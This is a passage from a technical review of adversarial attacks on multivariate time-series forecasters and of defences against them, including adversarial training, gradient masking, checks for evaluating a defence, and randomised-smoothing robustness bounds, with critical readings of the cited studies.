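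The same test shows whether a second surrogate is worth its computation. FreTS and SegRNN do similar damage to the same targets, so using both may add little variety. For some forecasters, no available surrogate comes close to a white-box attack. Against TimesNet, the best surrogate did 54% as much damage as a white-box attack on ETT, 29% on Electricity and 15% on Traffic. Training TimesNet on these perturbations would leave out most of what a white-box attacker could do, so a developer concerned about such attackers would need to include some attacks on TimesNet itself.

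Perturbations that give each reading a single false value seem the better choice for training on a surrogate's attacks. They transferred better in the one direct comparison, require no more computation, and match what a live attacker can inject. In a white-box test on ETT, MI-TGAM came close to its full strength after a single step, so running only one step would reduce the computation further.

However, the perturbations that transfer best may also be the hardest to train away. A forecaster can cancel the perturbation $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ at little cost by making its two weights equal, because neighbouring readings rarely differ much. It can resist $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ only by responding less to the level of the series. Suppose the two readings are practically equal, with variance $V$, and the best forecast on clean data is 0.9 times their value. If the attack raises or lowers both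 readings by $\epsilon$ with equal probability, training chooses the sum of the weights $S$ to minimise

$$(0.9 - S)^2\, V + \epsilon^2 S^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad S = 0.9\,\frac{V}{V + \epsilon^2}.$$

With a budget of a tenth of a standard deviation, training lowers $S$, and with it the attack's effect, by only 1%. With half a standard deviation, it lowers $S$ by 20%, but the forecaster then also underreacts to every real change in level by 20%. Longer windows give a forecaster more ways to check readings against each other, but they don't help against an attacker who shifts or scales the whole window.

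## Whether robustness carries over to attacks not used in training

A forecaster trained against one attack may face a different one in use. The new attack can differ in its surrogate, its budget, the type of limit on the perturbation, the readings it alters, or how it searches for damaging perturbations. The forecaster may also have to work on a different dataset.

If the training attack always found the worst permitted perturbation, the forecaster would resist every other attack within the same limits. A new surrogate or search method can therefore do extra damage only where the training attack missed that worst perturbation. An attack that has a larger budget, uses another type of limit or changes other readings can fall outside those limits, where even perfect training guarantees nothing. This fits the wind-power results of Heinrich and colleagues, whose German network also resisted attacks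 with a different goal but the same budget.

### A new surrogate or a new budget

Among image classifiers, robustness to new surrogates ranges from good to poor. PubDef lost little accuracy against attacks from public models not used in its training, but later transferred attacks defeated networks trained with ensemble adversarial training. Nobody seems to have trained a forecaster on one surrogate's perturbations and then attacked it with another's. The transfer results of Su and colleagues suggest that the outcome would depend on which two surrogates were used. FreTS and SegRNN produce nearly interchangeable perturbations, so training on one should help against the other, but neither would prepare a forecaster for most of what a white-box attack on TimesNet can do.

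A change of budget can make a hardened forecaster worse than an ordinary one. In the earlier example of two nearly equal readings with variance $V$, training against shifts of $\pm\epsilon$ in both lowers the sum of the weights from 0.9 to $S = 0.9\,V/(V+\epsilon^2)$. If the attacker then uses a budget of $\epsilon'$, the forecaster's mean squared error, leaving out what no model could predict, is $(0.9-S)^2V + \epsilon'^2S^2$, compared with $0.81\,\epsilon'^2$ for the ordinary forecaster. The two are equal when

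$$\epsilon' = \epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{V}{2V+\epsilon^2}}.$$

A forecaster trained with an attack budget of half a standard deviation has a higher error than an ordinary one under any attack smaller than a third of a standard deviation. When the training budget is small, the two have equal error at an attack size of about 71% of that budget.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta, 2024) reports a similar result for a model that predicts how many days a hard disk has left. One of the defences tested perturbs the gradients in each layer of the network during training, at a fixed strength of 7 on data scaled from 0 to 255. Under a one-step attack with a budget of 11, this defence cut the error from 0.298 to 0.116. With a budget of 3, the error was 0.125, no better than the undefended model's 0.124.

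A natural remedy is to vary the attack budget during training. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers with budgets drawn at random between zero and a maximum. The hard-disk study also tried a random strength, between 3 and 11, but this worsened the error at the smallest budget (0.142). That range excluded weak attacks and clean data, where an overcautious model loses the most accuracy.

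### A new type of limit

Most evidence on different types of limit comes from images. Kang and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 100 classes and tested them with 32 attacks of five types. Three types limited the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, or the total change. A fourth limited how much a compressed version of the image could change, and the fifth bent the image slightly, which they call elastic deformation.

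Training on elastic deformations gave little protection against the other types of attack. Beyond a certain budget, this training improved accuracy under large deformations but lowered accuracy under every other kind of attack. Testing at a single budget would not have revealed this, so Kang and colleagues recommend a range of budgets, from one that barely affects accuracy after training to one that does substantial damage.

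Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that some conflicts between types of attack are unavoidable. In their example, a classifier predicts a label of $+1$ or $-1$ from one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak ones. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 weak features, each averaging 0.2 in the label's direction with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 20 in that direction with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign matches the label 98% of the time.

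An attacker who can change every feature by 0.4 moves that sum from 20 to $-20$, but reduces the strong feature only from 1 to 0.6. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 to $-1$, but moves the sum only from 20 to 18. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists only the first attacker, and one that uses the sum resists only the second. Tramèr and Boneh showed that, averaged over the two attacks, no classifier can do better than one that always gives the same answer.

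This conflict also arises for linear forecasters, in a milder form. If the attacker can change each reading by up to $\epsilon$, the forecast shifts by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the changes can total at most $\epsilon$, the attacker does best to put them all into the reading with the largest weight, which shifts the forecast by $\epsilon\max_i|w_i|$. A forecaster with weights $(0.8, 0)$ has a worst-case shift of $0.8\,\epsilon$ under either cap. One with weights $(0.45, 0.45)$ is slightly less robust under the cap on each reading, with a shift of $0.9\,\epsilon$, but much more robust under the cap on the total, with a shift of $0.45\,\epsilon$. Training against the usual cap on each reading therefore favours forecasters that rely on few readings, and these are more exposed to a single large spike.

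A limit on Euclidean length is a compromise, because the largest shift is then $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which depends on both the size and the concentration of the weights. This may also explain a result that Kang and colleagues found with image networks. When the attack capped the change to each pixel, networks trained with a Euclidean limit were slightly less accurate than networks trained with that cap. They were more accurate under all the other attacks.

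A developer can train a model on several types of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh did this by computing one perturbation of each type for every image and training on the most damaging one. The error under each type was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than for networks trained on that type alone. An attacker can also mix types, for example by using half of the perturbation allowed for each. For linear models, mixing perturbations that obey two different size limits doesn't help the attacker, but mixing small pixel changes with rotations does. In a time series, the closest equivalent to a rotation is probably a shift along the time axis, such as one caused by a wrongly set clock.

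The evidence on forecasters is mixed. Tang and colleagues' load forecasters withstood strong attacks from templates not used in training. RDAT, which trained on capped changes, gave little or no protection in most tests against Zhang's uncapped attack.

### Other readings, series and sensors

Forecasting studies have most often tested changes in which series the attacker alters. Liu and colleagues trained their mini-max defence for attacks on about five series. When the attacker altered a different number, the defence helped at most settings on Traffic but only at some on Electricity. RDAT kept its lead when the attacker altered every sensor instead of a few, though much of that lead may be due to chance.

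The position of the perturbation within the look-back window also matters. The pretrained forecasters that Zhang and colleagues studied were most vulnerable to changes in the latest readings, so their attack altered the end of the window by default. But one model, Moirai, was also sensitive to changes at particular earlier positions, possibly because it processes the window in blocks. Training that perturbs only the latest readings could leave such positions unprotected.

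A longer input window gives the attacker more readings to alter. Zhang and colleagues let PGD alter half the readings in the window. When they lengthened the window from 128 readings to 512, PGD altered 256 readings instead of 64, and the error under attack rose more than sevenfold, although the clean forecasts improved. Robustness measured at one window length is therefore poor evidence of robustness at another, even for the same pretrained model.

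### When a new search method does more damage

The table compares PGD with the query-based attack SimBA on Zhang and colleagues' undefended models. It shows the average rise in error across their eight datasets, calculated from their results. They could not run PGD on the last two models, which convert readings into a fixed set of categories.

| Forecaster | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (queries) |
|---|---|---|
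| TimesFM | 3,305% | 224% |
| Moirai | 92% | 40% |
| UniTS | 47% | 7% |
| TimeMoE | 31% | 77% |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 135% |
| Chronos | – | 43% |

Of the first four models, TimeMoE is the most robust under PGD but the second most vulnerable under SimBA. If a query-based or transferred attack does more harm than a white-box attack, this suggests that the white-box attack missed some harmful perturbations.

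The suspected cause is gradient masking by TimeMoE's router, which picks a few of its many sub-networks for each input. A tiny change in a reading can change which sub-networks are picked and make the forecast jump. The gradient describes only how the forecast changes while the same sub-networks are in use, so it gives PGD no information about the jump. SimBA compares the forecasts before and after each change, so it can find a jump by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done, for instance, by attacking a version with fixed sub-networks.

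Rounding can produce the same effect in a simple model. Suppose a forecaster rounds the latest load to the nearest 10 megawatts and multiplies it by 0.9. For a reading of 504, it forecasts 450. The gradient with respect to the reading is zero, so PGD started from the clean reading leaves it unchanged. But raising the reading by 2, to 506, changes the rounded value to 510 and the forecast to 459. Without rounding, the same change would have raised the forecast by only 1.8. Rounding therefore makes the forecaster five times as vulnerable to this perturbation, while making it look robust to PGD. An attacker using a surrogate that doesn't round its inputs would find the weakness, because the surrogate's gradient shows that raising the reading raises the forecast.

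Adversarial training can also produce masking, even when it uses strong multi-step attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on handwritten digits using gradient attacks under three types of limit on how much the image could change. The network resisted attacks that capped the change to each pixel and appeared to resist the other two types, but attacks that used no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%.

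### Checking a defence

Most of these failures would show up in a few inexpensive tests:

1. Recompute every attack on the finished forecaster instead of reusing perturbations from the undefended one.
2. Use more attack steps than in training. Kang and colleagues trained with 10 steps and tested with 50, or 30 and 100 for elastic deformations, where the search is harder.
3. Start from several random points and keep the most damaging result. In the earlier two-reading example, a single start led PGD to the less harmful corner 17% of the time. With three starts, the chance that all of them go wrong is about 0.5%.
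4. Add a query-based attack and a transferred one, and check whether either does more harm than PGD.
5. Raise the budget step by step. The worst-case error cannot fall as the budget grows. Once the attacker can replace the whole window, a forecaster that still predicts well must be relying on something else, such as the calendar, or the attack isn't working.

Evaluations often omit random restarts. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention using them for their multi-attack models, so restarts might lower the accuracies they reported.

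Query-based attacks are informative tests only if they are allowed enough queries. Zhang and colleagues also ran ZOO, which estimates the gradient by nudging readings up and down, and it was the weakest of the three attacks. They limited it to 500 queries. A full gradient estimate takes 256 queries, two for each of the 128 readings, so the limit allowed fewer than two full estimates. A developer can run more queries than an outsider. Running 500 queries on each of 200 windows takes 100,000 forward passes, which is less computation than one epoch of ten-step PGD training on 10,000 windows.

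The developer should also take the highest error across the attacks on each window before averaging. Suppose one attack raises the error from 1 to 5 on half the windows, and a second does the same on the other half. Each attack alone gives an average error of 3, but an attacker who can pick the better one for each window causes an error of 5 on every window.

### Frequency-domain and online attacks

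Several recent attacks treat the window as a sum of waves of different frequencies, such as a slow weekly cycle and faster hour-to-hour changes. Each wave has a magnitude and a phase (its position in time), and the attacker looks for changes to these that damage the forecast.

*TSFAdv*, presented at ICML in 2026, does this with queries alone. It first measures which frequencies the forecaster is sensitive to, then concentrates its search there, trying random changes and combining them in proportion to the damage they do. This reduces the number of queries because there are fewer numbers to search over. Nudging each of 96 readings up and down takes 192 queries, while doing the same to the magnitudes and phases of five waves, which are ten numbers, takes 20. With 200 queries per attack, *TSFAdv* reports median improvements of 39% and 26% on two measures of how badly the forecast's shape is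 distorted, over seven types of forecaster. One measure compares the shapes of two curves after allowing for stretching in time, and the other compares their slopes.

*TSFAdv* concludes that existing defences are ineffective against such changes. If the attack kept to the same cap on each reading as the training attack, then training missed damaging perturbations within that cap. Slow waves may be particularly hard to defend against because they move neighbouring readings together.

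*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a white-box attack that uses frequencies to steer the forecast towards a false target. It adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack from image classification, which jointly minimises the size of the perturbation and the distance to the target, using a standard optimiser instead of the signs of gradients. An added loss brings the forecast's frequencies closer to the target's and keeps the input's frequencies close to the original, which should make the tampering less conspicuous.

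On PatchTST, a transformer-based forecaster, the average distance from the false target over six datasets was 0.313 without an attack. PGD reduced it to 0.241, the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack to 0.211, and the full method to 0.200. About three-quarters of the improvement over PGD therefore came from the optimiser and the rest from the frequencies.

The PGD in this comparison also seems to have been weak. The second forecaster, DLinear, is linear, so every local minimum of the squared distance to the target is a global one, and PGD with enough steps should find the best permitted perturbation. Yet *Fre-CW* came closer to the target on all six datasets. Unless the two attacks had different limits on the perturbation, PGD had stopped too early. A developer could probably get most of the benefit of *Fre-CW* by using a better-tuned PGD in both training and testing.

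Online attacks, such as that of Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, instead restrict the attacker to recent data and selected time steps. A forecaster that truly resisted perturbations of the whole window would also resist these, because they are a subset of those perturbations. However, measuring the error over all steps can hide the damage. If an attack multiplies the error by 2.42 on a tenth of the steps, and those steps are otherwise typical, the overall root-mean-square error rises by only 22%. A defence test should therefore report the error on the attacked steps alongside the clean error on the same steps. The clean error is needed for comparison because this attack tends to pick steps that are already hard to predict.

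### A new dataset

Krishan and colleagues describe their hard-disk study as showing the "transferability" of attacks and defences. They first used an LSTM to predict the next value of a household's electricity use, averaged by day into about 1,400 samples. They then used a different type of LSTM to predict the days left before a hard disk fails, using nine years of sensor readings from one model of disk.

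Krishan and colleagues trained the second model from scratch on the hard-disk data, computed new attacks on it, and hardened it with new perturbed examples. Their study shows that the same method can be applied to two datasets, but it doesn't show that a forecaster hardened on one dataset stays robust on another. They used only white-box attacks and left transfer between models to future work.

Their more successful defence adds copies of the inputs, perturbed at several budgets, to the training data. The table gives the hard-disk model's root-mean-square error under PGD started from zero.

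| Budget (data from 0 to 255) | Undefended | Trained on perturbed copies |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| 7 | 0.251 | 0.013 |
| 11 | 0.361 | 0.013 |

The attack multiplied the undefended model's error by five but barely changed the defended model's, which is suspiciously good. Krishan and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the attack on the defended model. If they reused perturbations from the undefended model, that model was a fixed surrogate in both training and testing, and the defended model may only have learned to cancel that surrogate's perturbations. If they recomputed them, a flat error over such a range of budgets could be a sign of gradient masking. They also tested each defended model only with the type of attack it had trained on.

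The error on clean data fell by 82% as well, so the extra training greatly improved the model even without an attack. The study's main figures, error reductions of 72.41% on electricity and 94.81% on hard disks, combine this improvement with the gain in robustness. Both figures match a comparison of the undefended model under attack with the defended model on *clean* data. When both models are attacked, the electricity figure falls to 67%, while the hard-disk figure barely changes.

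The other defence, which perturbs gradients inside the network, fails the check that error should rise with the attack budget. Under one-step attacks, the error of the fixed-strength version fell from 0.125 at a budget of 3 to 0.113 at a budget of 9, while that of the random-strength version stayed between 0.140 and 0.142. The random-strength version's error hardly depends on the attack and is about twice the undefended model's clean error, which suggests that this model was poor even before it was attacked.

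The pretrained forecasters provide better evidence on new datasets, because Zhang and colleagues applied the same frozen models to all eight datasets. PGD raised the error of UniTS by 6% on daily births in the United States and by 146% on retail sales. The attacks were not equally strong, because the attack budget depended on the variance of each window, but the gap is still very wide. Testing UniTS only on births would not have shown a developer how vulnerable it was on sales. These models had no defence, and it is unknown whether adversarial training would narrow such gaps.

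### A guarantee that does not depend on the attack

Randomised smoothing averages forecasts over many noisy copies of the input window. A small deliberate change to the window has little effect on this average, because the noisy copies of the altered window look much like those of the original. The resulting robustness guarantee covers every perturbation up to a given size, whatever surrogate or search method produced it.

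*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, which applied smoothing to single series, calls a forecaster robust at an input window if no perturbation smaller than a set size can move the predicted distribution for any future step by more than a set distance. This is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. It has the same units as the forecast, and a limit of 20 megawatts also means that the mean forecast moves by at most 20 megawatts. The definition can also require that a forecast stay consistent when one new, possibly falsified, reading arrives and the window moves forward.

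Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to several series and proved a bound that holds for perturbations of any size. Let $G(r)$ be the smoothed forecaster's probability that all the series stay at or below chosen levels $r$, and $G_\delta(r)$ the same probability when the attacker adds $\delta$. With $d$ series and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\sup_r \big|G(r) - G_\delta(r)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|,$$

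where $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all readings of all series. If the right-hand side is 0.1, for example, a clean probability of 80% stays between 70% and 90% under any such attack.

The paper's experiments use ten series and $\sigma = 0.1$, which makes the factor $\sqrt d/\sigma$ about 32. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once $\|\delta\|$ exceeds about 0.03. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over ten series of 96 readings, changes each reading by about 0.001, a hundredth of $\sigma$. The attacks in the same paper could change a reading by half the largest value in the window.

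The bound is looser than it needs to be. The smoothed probability is an average over Gaussian noise, and the attack only moves the centre of that noise by $\|\delta\|$. No probability can then change by more than

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is a standard fact about two Gaussians with the same spread, and the number of series does not enter into it. The table compares the two bounds for ten series of 96 readings and $\sigma = 0.1$.

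| Size of perturbation | Change per reading, if spread evenly | Bound of Liu and colleagues | Gaussian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 32 points | 4 points |
| 0.032 | 0.001 | 100 points | 13 points |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | None | 38 points |
| 0.4 | 0.013 | None | 95 points |

The sharper bound remains informative for perturbations about ten times as large, but these are still small. Increasing the noise would extend the range of both bounds in proportion, but on Electricity, tripling the noise raised the clean loss from 0.218 to 0.305.

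Even a tight bound on probabilities does not limit the size of the error, because an attack that moves 13 percentage points of probability could move them to an extremely high load. The developer also has to limit the forecaster's output. If the output always lies between 0 and 1,000 megawatts, that attack can shift the average forecast by at most 130 megawatts. The guarantee also applies to an exact average over the noise, which the developer has to estimate from samples. With 100 samples, an estimated probability near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

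The models that Liu and colleagues tested do not quite have this guarantee. The theorem assumes that the noise has the same standard deviation for every reading, but in the experiments it was proportional to the reading. A reading of zero therefore received no noise, so even the smallest change to it is not hidden, and the theorem gives no limit on that change's effect.
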